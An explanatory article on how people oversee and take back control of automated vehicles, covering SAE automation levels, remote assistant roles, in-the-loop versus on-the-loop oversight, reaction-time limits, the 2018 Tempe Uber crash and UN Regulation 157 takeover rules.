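# Human override, emergency stop and escalation in autonomous vehicles

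## Automated driving and the people who can intervene

Human override of an automated vehicle means that a person takes back the driving, orders the vehicle to stop, or gets help from someone who can. Suppose a car driving itself in the middle lane of a motorway begins to move left. The road ahead looks clear, there is no exit nearby, and the display shows no explanation. The person in the driver's seat cannot tell whether someone has attacked the car, a part has failed, or the car is correctly making room for an ambulance that only its sensors have detected. Grabbing the wheel would probably help if a part has failed, but it might do nothing if an attacker controls the steering, and it could cause a crash if the car is making room for an ambulance.

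What the person can do depends on how much of the driving the car has taken on, and on who else can reach it.

### Who drives, who watches, who provides the fallback

Engineers and many lawmakers use terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary document from an association of engineers. The document, usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to how the person and the system divide the work. Intervention is hardest to define at Levels 2, 3 and 4.

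| Level | Steers, brakes, accelerates | Watches the road | Provides the fallback | If a person asks for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | System lets go at once |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks or the vehicle plainly fails | System lets go at once |
| 4 | System | System | System | System may delay, and the vehicle may have no controls to hand over |

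An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving for a sustained period, including watching the road and reacting to it. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 qualify. The person behind the wheel of a car with a Level 2 feature is still the driver, even if the feature steers for an hour, because that person must still watch for hazards such as a stalled lorry.

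Level 3 is awkward because the person need not watch the road but has to stay "receptive". J3016 compares this to noticing a fire alarm ring without having monitored it. A Level 3 user should notice a takeover request (the signal from the car asking the person to resume driving) or a burst tyre that drags the car to one side, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. After a takeover request, the ADS can keep driving for at least several seconds. But in the case of the unexplained lane change, there has been no request or burst tyre, and J3016 does not require a Level 3 user to be looking at the road when the car starts to change lanes.

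The levels describe the role a design assigns to a person, regardless of what the person actually does. Someone who has fallen asleep behind the wheel at Level 3 is still the designated fallback. The levels also apply to features rather than whole cars. A single car might offer Level 2 assistance on the highway, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 parking, so the user's duties depend on which feature is in use.

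Every feature at these three levels has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. One feature might work only on access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, and another only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The boundary can be unclear. J3016 describes a highway feature that needs visible lane lines but can use its map and the vehicle in front to get through a short stretch where they are faded. When it reaches a longer stretch, it prompts the person to take over.

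Fallback is the response when the ADS can no longer drive normally because something has failed or the vehicle is leaving its domain. Either a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a stop. A Level 3 system may sometimes manage the stop by itself, for instance when there is an empty shoulder beside it, but its makers cannot promise that it always will. The makers of a Level 4 system must guarantee that it can always stop without a person's help.

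The stop should end in a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A commentator at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found this definition ambiguous. Under proposed guidance for the United Nations' rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The possible stopping places listed are the current lane, the shoulder, somewhere off the highway and the nearest parking spot.

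### Who can step in, and with what

Some people around an automated vehicle must respond before it acts (a human in the loop), while others watch it act by itself and can step in (a human on the loop). Their physical means of intervening differ more than you would expect from their job titles.

- A driver has the steering wheel, the pedals and the gear selector. At Level 2 the driver can use them at any moment, and so can the Level 3 user, who becomes the driver by doing so.
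- A test safety driver has the same controls in a vehicle whose makers want it to manage without them, and watches the road throughout. California's rules of 28 April 2026 make manufacturers begin with a safety driver before they go on to driverless testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).
- A passenger has no part in the driving. In a vehicle without usable controls the most a passenger can do is demand a stop, and J3016 imagines an emergency stop lever for this. The ADS then carries the stop out, on the shoulder if one is available and otherwise in its path.
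- A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras and sends information or advice, such as a new path around roadworks. The assistant has no steering wheel or brake, and the ADS goes on driving.
- A remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates and changes gear from a distance, with authority to overrule the ADS. All of this depends on the communication link.
- A fleet supervisor sends vehicles out, takes them out of service and summons help. Supervisors act on a vehicle mostly by giving it or its staff instructions, and one supervisor may be responsible for many vehicles.
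- Police officers and firefighters can direct the vehicle by voice or gesture, which works only if the ADS recognises what they mean. Once it has stopped they can get at the machine itself.

The last group depends heavily on the company. In a guide for emergency services in California, the robotaxi firm Waymo (2024) explains how to apply the parking brake, disable the autonomous mode and turn the vehicle off. Its protocol for Texas divides company staff into three teams. Remote assistants support the vehicle and report any encounter with first responders. According to Waymo, a separate remote team then talks to the officers, confirms that the car will stay put, and can tell them how to disengage the system, disconnect the power or drive the car manually. Roadside staff come to the scene and can move the car. A firefighter may therefore need to speak to the company by telephone before taking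 control of a robotaxi that is blocking a hydrant.

California requires that first responders have access to a manual override and a two-way link on which the company answers within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

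Remote staff are the hardest to classify. *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the U.S. Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, makes the same distinction as J3016. A remote driver is responsible for the driving task, whereas a remote assistant helps with decisions or the path while the ADS keeps control. Companies and legislators give remote staff different powers and disagree about where assistance ends and driving begins. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) surveys the arrangements then in use or on offer, including those of two developers, Argo AI and Voyage. At Argo AI, the remote person could only authorise an action that the ADS had recommended. Staff at Voyage could start with a simple command such as "Proceed", draw a path if that didn't suffice, and finally drive the car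 with a wheel and pedals. Germany's 2021 law created a "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres that the ADS offers, suggest others, or deactivate the vehicle. If a car behaves unexpectedly, a person with a deactivation command can shut it down, while a person with only an approval button cannot, even if both are called remote operators.

Some of these roles also differ between legal systems, and *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on the website NewlyPossible.org, compares them by jurisdiction. J3016 allows the person who provides the fallback at Level 3 to drive remotely from outside the vehicle. The United Nations' text on ADS requires its fallback user to be inside the vehicle, correctly seated, and touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. A discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) repeats J3016's definition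 of a minimal risk condition nearly word for word, except that only the ADS or a fallback-ready person in the vehicle may bring the vehicle to that condition. European Union law adds an intermediate role, the on-board operator, who rides in a fully automated vehicle and may request a stop or confirm certain manoeuvres but never drives.

The UN text, announced in June, would also require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and report how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). It is not yet binding. Under a notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement do so (United Nations, 2026).

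### Attacked, broken or mistaken

In an attack, someone deliberately makes the vehicle behave wrongly or tampers with the information or commands it relies on. In a malfunction, a part or a piece of software stops working as designed. In a misjudgement, no one has interfered and everything works to specification, but the ADS misreads the scene, or reads it correctly and chooses badly.

The best-known attack on a moving car involved a vehicle without an ADS. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, drove it on a highway near St. Louis. Greenberg had agreed to the experiment without knowing what they would do. He lost control of the ventilation, radio and windscreen wipers. Then the accelerator stopped working, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Greenberg could not make it speed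 up, even though he was awake and holding the wheel, which cannot be relied on at Level 3. Later, in a car park, the researchers disabled the brakes. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days of the story's publication.

Without his advance knowledge, Greenberg would have noticed only that the car was losing speed on an open road. A malfunction or a misjudgement by the driving system can produce the same effect. In one J3016 example, a radar sensor fails and the Level 3 system slows down while it issues a request for the person to take over. If the request comes late or not at all, the person feels only the slowing. In another example, a Level 4 vehicle stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag.

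The remote assistant in that story is lucky that the bag is visible on the screen. If an attacker had stopped the vehicle, or if a sensor whose output the assistant can't see had failed, the screen would show only a stationary car and an empty road. The screen itself could also be attacked. The Volpe Center analysed a hypothetical but realistic system in which a remote operator sends an automated truck points to follow, and identified more than 90 threat scenarios, including attacks through the trucks and through the control centre. This paper analysis doesn't measure how likely any of the scenarios is, but it does mean that a truck heading somewhere unexpected may have misinterpreted a genuine instruction or may be following a forged one.

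Telling the causes apart matters because they affect which controls the person can still use. After a misjudgement, the wheel and brakes work normally, and taking over solves the immediate problem. After a malfunction, they may not work normally. J3016 gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that pulls the car to the left whenever it brakes, which it will do just as hard with a human driving. An attack, like the one on the Jeep, may disable the controls the person needs to take over.

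### Runaway autonomy and pedal error

Runaway autonomy occurs when an ADS keeps acting against the intent of the people responsible for it, with no attacker involved. It can begin with a malfunction or a misjudgement, but it is a runaway only if the behaviour continues. For example, a car would be a runaway if it drove past the place where its operator had ordered it to stop, and then past the next one. A car that stops for an empty bag and moves off when a remote assistant clears it is not a runaway, because it has recovered from its mistake. The people responsible are those who answer for the vehicle, such as the person who engaged the system in a private car or the company running a robotaxi, so a robotaxi isn't a runaway just because its passenger would have preferred another street.

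J3016 lets a Level 4 system delay handing over control, so a car that doesn't do so as soon as it is asked is not necessarily a runaway. In a tight curve, the system may release the steering gradually as the person's grip on the wheel shows that they are driving again. In a fast convoy with small gaps, it may first take the car out of the line. For some seconds, the delay could feel the same as a runaway to the person pulling at the wheel. J3016 describes roles and imposes no requirements, so it sets no time after which a delay counts as a refusal.

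Pedal error differs from a runaway but can look much the same to a bystander. A driver means to brake, presses the accelerator instead, and presses harder as the car speeds up. As in a runaway, the car is not doing what the driver intends, and the driver may sincerely report that it took off by itself. But the car is responding to the accelerator and will stop accelerating when the driver releases the pedal. In a runaway, the driver may not be pressing any pedal. Records of the pedal positions and of whether the ADS was engaged can usually distinguish the two afterwards, but they are little help to the driver at the time.

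## Human in the loop and human on the loop

Whether a person can correct a vehicle's mistake depends partly on what the vehicle does before the person responds. One car may need its driver's approval before it changes lanes, while another changes lanes by itself unless the driver objects. Even if the two cars have identical buttons and displays, the first stays in its lane when the driver does nothing, while the second moves over.

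### Approval and veto

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default, but they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. An older scale of automation places approval at level 5 and a short veto window at level 6, treating the difference as a small increase in automation. Baum and Laux object that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, because at level 6 the machine no longer needs the person in order to act.

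These definitions apply to one decision at a time. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car needs confirmation for lane changes, chooses its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The same person is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Someone could also set the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand, which they count as on-the-loop control exercised in advance.

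Other writers use the terms more loosely. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), "human in the loop" has roots in aviation, where the person must prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and in machine learning, where people's answers help train the system. You therefore can't tell from a job description that puts someone "in the loop" whether the vehicle will wait for that person before acting.

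A person can meet either definition and still be in charge only in name. A remote worker who has to approve hundreds of manoeuvres per shift, and does so without looking, is still in the loop because no car moves without the worker's click. But *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) holds that such routine approval provides no oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this rubber-stamping to the volume of decisions. The on-the-loop equivalent is someone who sits behind the wheel and doesn't watch, or who watches but has no authority to intervene. Baum and Laux hold that the person needs the ability, information and authority to intervene as well as the right causal position. One test is whether the person's presence would have changed the outcome of a bad manoeuvre.

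### From trigger to effect

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped behind a lorry and cannot determine whether the lorry is parked or waiting at a junction. It sends a request to a remote assistant, who sees the camera views and a proposed path around the lorry. The assistant decides whether the lorry is parked and the path looks clear, then approves or rejects the path. If the assistant approves, the ADS drives around the lorry while still monitoring traffic. If nobody answers, the robotaxi stays where it is.

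A human on the loop has to notice when to intervene. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an arrangement of this kind. An automated driving system (ADS) drove Uber's test vehicles along mapped routes in Tempe, Arizona, while an operator watched the road. A tablet showed the route and the vehicle's movement. If the operator decided that something was wrong, they could switch off the ADS immediately by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. If the operator did nothing, the ADS carried on with its plan.

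Uber's vehicles also sounded an alert for the operator to take over in some situations, such as when a vehicle was about to leave the mapped area. If the operator didn't respond, the vehicle sounded another alert and gradually slowed down. In these situations the operator was still on the loop but didn't have to notice the problem unaided.

Each sequence contains an intervention point, when a person can intervene, either at the vehicle's request or unprompted, before the vehicle's action takes effect or can no longer be corrected. For the robotaxi behind the lorry, the request clearly marks this point. The Uber operator could intervene from when a hazard became visible until braking or steering could no longer help, but there might be no signal marking the start or end of that period.

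### When nobody answers

A vehicle may get no response to a request for human help because the connection has dropped, the driver is asleep, or too many vehicles have sent requests at once, as Waymo's did during a power outage in San Francisco. Designers have to decide in advance what the vehicle will do if no response comes.

| Default | Where it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The vehicle is stationary and out of the way | It is standing on a railway crossing or blocking a fire engine |
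| Proceed | Every available option is safe, as with two equally good routes | The vehicle asked because it could not tell whether the way was clear |
| Slow down | The hazard is far off and the traffic behind has room | The hazard is too close, or fast traffic is close behind |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | The ADS can still find and reach a safe stopping place | The only place it can reach is a live lane, or the fault affects the brakes or steering |

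A moving vehicle keeps travelling while it waits for a response. If a car on a motorway requests permission to change lanes and gets no answer, it continues in its present lane, which is fine only until the lane ends.

If a vehicle proceeds when its request for approval goes unanswered, the human has only a veto. For example, if a robotaxi requests permission to pass a lorry and then passes after five seconds without a reply, the remote assistant is on the loop, even if the screen still has an "approve" button. The vehicle would also treat a broken link as consent. It might be safer for a moving vehicle to hold its course briefly, then slow down, and head for a minimal risk condition if there is still no answer.

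### Whether there is enough time

An intervention can only work if

time available > time to notice + understand + decide + transmit + act.

The available time runs from when the problem can first be perceived to the last moment when a control input could prevent the harm. Transmission takes almost no time for a person at the wheel, but for a remote person it includes delays in both the video and the command. The time to act includes moving a hand or foot and the vehicle's first response.

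Suppose, for illustration, that a remote supervisor needs three seconds to notice a problem, three to understand it, two to decide, one for transmission and one to act. In those ten seconds, a car at 30 mph travels 134 m. It then needs about 13 m more to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², the limit Uber set for its automated braking. The supervisor can therefore prevent a collision by braking only if the hazard is perceptible when the car is at least 147 m away.

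If a pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead, the car travels 27 m before the braking has to start, which takes about two seconds. A remote supervisor who needs ten seconds can't respond in time. Cutting the transmission time from one second to a tenth of a second would save only 12 m, because most of the ten seconds goes on noticing and thinking. On these figures, remote supervision can't protect against people stepping into the road, a car ahead that brakes suddenly, or a sudden swerve by the vehicle itself. An emergency stop that depended on somebody's approval would also come too late. Telephone calls are slower still. A car at 30 mph covers about 400 m in the 30 seconds that California allows a company to answer first responders, and a mile in the two minutes it allows for directing a fleet out of a closed area.

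A driver in the seat may react fast enough to intervene. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) puts the time needed to perceive, comprehend and respond to a road hazard at 1.5 to 2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 20 to 27 m. Response time depends heavily on whether the driver expects a hazard. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every trial contained a hazard. In the most comparable condition of a second experiment, where only half the trials contained one, they took 1.67 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels almost 19 m in the extra time, and hazards are far rarer on real roads than in either experiment.

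Slower interventions are still useful when the vehicle is stationary, when it announces a manoeuvre well in advance, or when the trouble continues. If a runaway vehicle drives past one stopping place, a remote supervisor who needs ten seconds to intervene may still have time to stop it before the next, provided it responds to the command.

### Koopman's six roles

The definitions of "in" and "on" the loop don't directly say who has to notice the problem. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, makes this one of the main distinctions in a longer list of jobs. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, describes six roles, each with an on-site and a remote version:

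- An operator continuously controls at least one part of the driving, such as the steering.
- A supervisor watches the whole time and must step in when necessary, even if the vehicle doesn't ask for help.
- A decision-maker answers specific questions from the vehicle, such as whether a traffic light is red, and doesn't have to watch in between.
- A responder deals with incidents that the ADS is not equipped for, such as a crash or a vehicle that has got itself stuck.
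- A person on standby waits to take up one of the other roles, and has to be alert enough to do so in time.
- A maintainer charges, cleans, checks and repairs the vehicle, and may have to judge whether a fault makes it unsafe to continue.

Suppose a remote worker's only control is a stop button. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), a report by the British transport consultancy TRL, classifies remote operators by how much control they have, much as J3016 does. That doesn't establish whether the worker must keep watching the screen. Koopman's scheme does, because it classifies the worker as a supervisor if the company expects them to spot trouble, and as a decision-maker if the vehicle is supposed to ask whether it should stop. A company that confuses the two roles might give one worker twenty vehicles to supervise because the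 same worker could comfortably answer questions from twenty.

If all the remote staff on standby are busy, the vehicle's request waits in a queue before anyone notices it. Maintainers are usually far from any intervention point, but their work helps determine whether the brakes respond when someone presses the pedal.

The six roles don't specify what the vehicle does until a person answers. A remote decision-maker who is asked about a lane change is in the loop if the car waits for the answer, and on the loop if it goes ahead after five seconds without one. The roles describe people's work better than the two-way split does, but they can't replace it. Anyone who uses the term "remote decision-maker" also has to state what the vehicle does in the meantime.

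Koopman also uses the roles in a dispute about responsibility. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, says in its guidance that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions. Koopman replies that if an assistant's answer changes what the vehicle does, the assistant has contributed to the result, and that if it changes nothing, there was no reason to ask. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman cites a federal preliminary report in which a remote operator's mistake contributed to a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus. The argument seems right about causation, but it doesn't settle how to divide liability among the worker, the employer and the manufacturer, a question Koopman defers.

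### The case for on-the-loop oversight

On-the-loop oversight is attractive because the ADS can handle fast, routine driving without pausing for approval, while a person catches its occasional mistakes. To catch a mistake, the person must be watching, notice the problem, judge it correctly, and have time to act. If each condition held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had held, the person would succeed only about 66% of the time.

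Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) warns that relying on a person in, on or near the loop to oversee complex systems could be disastrous. That warning is too strong when a person is answering a simple query from a parked robotaxi, but it is reasonable when a person has to catch rare errors at speed.

Correct judgement is difficult because an unusual action may be the right one. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, on-the-loop monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. A driver has no such signal when the car makes way for an ambulance that only its sensors have detected. Even a driver who judges perfectly can have too little time to intervene. Judgement and time matter only if the person is watching and notices something, a problem psychologists have long studied.

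In the 1940s and 1950s, Mackworth's research on radar operators showed that people get worse at spotting infrequent signals the longer they watch. *Underload on the Road* summarises later work in which performance fell mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levelled off.

Driving simulator experiments have found something similar. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly, and they rated the task as demanding and stressful. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton then asked 60 licensed drivers to distinguish vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions from those stopped safely. Accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 per cent over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019).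 Even in the first ten minutes, the best success rate was about 88 per cent.

Some of this decline also occurs in manual driving. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers et al., 2025) describes another experiment by Greenlee's group that compared automated and manual driving on the same 40-minute task. People detected fewer hazards over time in both conditions, but they got worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles only in the automated car. In Scanlon and colleagues' own experiment, 28 people completed two one-hour simulated drives, one manual and one in which they only monitored the car. Monitoring produced more eye closure and more of the brain activity associated with fatigue. These signs grew stronger over time in both drives, and people also weaved more within their lane as the manual drive went on.

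Hazards are also easier to miss when they are rare. Kosovicheva and colleagues showed 16 drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. The drivers' miss rate was more than twice as high when 4% of the clips contained a hazard as when half did, mostly because they became less willing to report a hazard rather than less able to distinguish one. In another experiment, with 32 drivers and hazard rates of 10% and 1%, telling half of the participants about the effect beforehand didn't help them.

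Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the same data with danger ratings from 48 other drivers to test whether people also miss highly dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. When told after every clip whether they had been right, participants missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often if hazards were rare. The effect was much weaker without this feedback. This makes the result hard to apply to real supervisors, who usually get no feedback when they overlook a hazard that the ADS then handles. On the other hand, the failures they are watching for may be far rarer than one clip in a hundred.

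Some evidence also favours the human monitor. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of different lengths before showing them a road scene. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how fast they detected an imminent hazard ahead. People who look up in time will probably see something directly in front of them. But the participants only had to press a button, and the experiment gives no evidence that an unprompted person will look up at the right moment.

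### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | ADS | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her but takes her for a vehicle | Still looking down |
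| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

Between the first detection and the emergency, the ADS kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had designed the one-second pause in braking to avoid violent reactions to false alarms and to let the operator take control, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking only to soften an impact.

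The operator was streaming a video on a phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, including 23 times in about the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. That was enough time, but human oversight failed because it assumed the operator would be watching. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken manual control three seconds after an alert that the ADS was disengaging. A single response proves little, but it suggests that she could take over when prompted.

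The Uber operator in the Tempe crash was distracted by a video she was streaming. The NTSB treats her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails. Uber's vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. However, choosing to stream a video is different from a lapse of attention, and one crash can't show how often an operator who is trying to watch would miss a pedestrian. The operator broke the rules, but Uber had also left her as the main safeguard in an emergency. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Koopman argues that it is unjust to make operators scapegoats for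 an inherently unsafe way of operating.

Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid interference between radars. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that system switched on and no response from the driver. The vehicle avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but braking hard by default would have required no action from the operator.

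### Driver monitoring and shorter shifts

A defender of on-the-loop oversight could reply that the Tempe crash only shows what happens when nobody checks on the person who is watching. Uber added such checks when it resumed testing in December 2018, returning to two-person crews and installing a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, down from a maximum of ten hours of driving.

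A chime in the last seconds might not have been enough to prevent the collision. If it had sounded after three seconds of looking down, the operator would have heard it about three seconds before impact. By the NTSB's figures, she had to be braking fully by about two seconds before impact to stop short of the woman, which left about one second to look up, understand and brake. The camera would probably have helped more by detecting her earlier glances down, including seven of at least three seconds in the final minutes alone. The chime might then have broken the habit, or a supervisor might have ended the drive.

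This crash offers weaker support for shorter shifts. It happened about 39 minutes after the vehicle reached public roads, well within the new two-hour limit, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. If attention declines mostly in the first 15 minutes, a two-hour limit can't prevent that decline. The limit may still reduce the sleepiness that builds up over a long day.

Drivers can also miss hazards while watching the road. The people in Greenlee's experiments missed some even though they had nothing to do except watch for them. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, an experiment that recorded brain activity, suggests that such messages could help keep people attentive during partially automated driving. Scanlon and colleagues found that brain signals revealed declining vigilance earlier than behavioural measures did, including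 when recorded with a small set of sensors worn around the ear. A car with such sensors might be able to warn a driver whose eyes are open but whose attention is fading. Scanlon's experiment tested only whether the decline could be detected sooner, so it's still unclear whether such warnings would help drivers notice more hazards.

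## Taking over manual control

A driver who has noticed a problem still has to take control from the car. Some takeovers begin with a request from the ADS, perhaps because the lane markings have disappeared. In others, the driver brakes or steers without a request. Unrequested takeovers are normal at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road. Both kinds happen at Level 3, although the design relies mainly on takeover requests.

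After a takeover request, the software can treat a grip on the wheel as the driver's response. Without a request, it has to distinguish a deliberate push on the wheel from an accidental bump. If it ignores a deliberate push, a frightened driver has to fight the car for control, and if it hands over control after an accidental bump, nobody is driving.

### How an input cancels the automation

When a driver turns the wheel, a sensor in the steering measures the force. The software compares the strength and duration of that force with a threshold. If the input exceeds the threshold, the system stops steering and the display shows that the driver is in charge. Pedals and buttons work in much the same way, with their own thresholds.

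*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out these steps in detail for one type of Level 3 feature, the automated lane keeping system. It can drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Different driver inputs have different effects on the system.

| What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Presses the off control deliberately, while steering or holding the wheel | The whole system switches off |
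| Holds the wheel and steers firmly enough | The whole system switches off |
| Holds the wheel and brakes harder than the system is braking | The whole system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system without holding the wheel | The driver controls the braking, the system keeps steering, and a takeover request begins |
| Switches on the indicator | A takeover request begins |
| Takes hold of the wheel during a takeover request, while attentive | The whole system switches off |

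The regulation requires the steering threshold to be a "reasonable" combination of force and duration but gives no figure. The threshold must vary with signs of whether the driver is paying attention, such as looking at the road or the mirrors. Attention matters because a driver who is looking ahead and pulls the wheel probably wants to steer, while one who has turned round to reach for a bag on the back seat may have knocked the wheel with a knee.

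The off control needs similar protection, such as requiring a double press or a long press. The car must also make sure that the driver is steering at that moment, either by having the button on the wheel or by checking that the driver is holding the wheel. Otherwise someone could switch off the automated steering at 130 km/h without holding the wheel.

Braking without holding the wheel produces a partial cancellation, in which the driver controls the speed but the system still steers. This is safer than dropping the steering as soon as the driver touches the brake, but the driver may believe they have taken over completely, or may not realise that they have taken over anything. The takeover request is meant to end this state quickly. Level 2 cars vary in how they respond to the pedals. In the cars studied in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*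 (Wang and Zhou, 2026), braking commonly switched off the automatic speed control, whereas pressing the accelerator might switch it off or only override it for a while.

Under Regulation 157, the car may weaken or ignore a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. It may also delay switching off the automated system during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. When the car moves left for an ambulance that only its sensors have detected, the rule could stop a startled driver from steering back into the ambulance's path. But if the sensors are wrong, the rule also lets the car resist a driver who is right. The car must record any input it weakens or ignores, but this only helps investigators afterwards.

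### Controls that work under stress

A frightened driver is likely to brake or turn the wheel, as they have done thousands of times before. An override that requires finding a menu, or remembering that this car needs a double press, is a poor choice for an emergency. Designers can protect the off control against accidental presses because the pedals and wheel offer a quicker way to take over. Drivers who move between cars would also benefit if the same action had the same effect in all of them. Now, pressing the brake may cancel everything in one car and only the speed control in another.

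The brake pedal also needs a path to the brakes that works when the ADS has failed. In many cars, pressing the pedal pushes fluid towards the brakes, so the driver can slow the car even if the ADS computer has frozen. If the pedal only sends an electronic request through that computer, one fault can disable both the ADS and the means of overriding it. An electronic pedal can be safe if it has separate wiring, power and processing. An independent path matters even more in a cyberattack, because the attacker may be trying to disable the controls.

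Drivers also need to know whether they or the system is driving. Regulation 157 requires a dedicated symbol, such as a steering wheel with the word "AUTO", and a second signal that the driver can notice without looking straight at it. The second signal must change when a takeover request begins, for example by flashing or changing colour, and the display must show a picture of hands on a steering wheel. When the system switches off, the symbol disappears. The car must also sound a warning unless the driver has just responded to a request that included one.

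When a Level 3 feature switches off, the car must not automatically enter a lower-level mode that continues to steer or control the speed. Without this rule, a driver who cancelled the feature could be left in a Level 2 mode, with the car still steering and the driver now required to supervise it.

The system may need to hand over steering gradually. A driver who steers against it has to use more force than usual, and if the resistance suddenly disappears, that force can turn the wheel too far. The regulation therefore allows some corrective steering to continue after the takeover and fade as the driver gets used to driving again. Emergency braking and stability control must also remain available.

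### From first touch to stable driving

A takeover has no single obvious end. The driver first touches the wheel or a pedal, then makes an input that changes the car's course or speed. It may take longer to regain situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. A driver can grab the wheel in a second without knowing which lane is free. Stable driving may come later still.

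Researchers use different endpoints when they measure takeover time, so their figures are hard to compare. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the request to the first conscious control input. Experimenters usually detect this input when the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. The review leaves out the simpler measure of when the hands return to the wheel, which seems to be closer to a reflex, partly because earlier studies found that it hardly changes between situations.

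A driver who has turned the steering wheel two degrees may not yet understand the scene. In a 2013 experiment that the review covers, people who had seven seconds to respond made their first input after 2.9 seconds on average, but still had poor situation awareness. Seven seconds has nevertheless become a common time allowance in this research.

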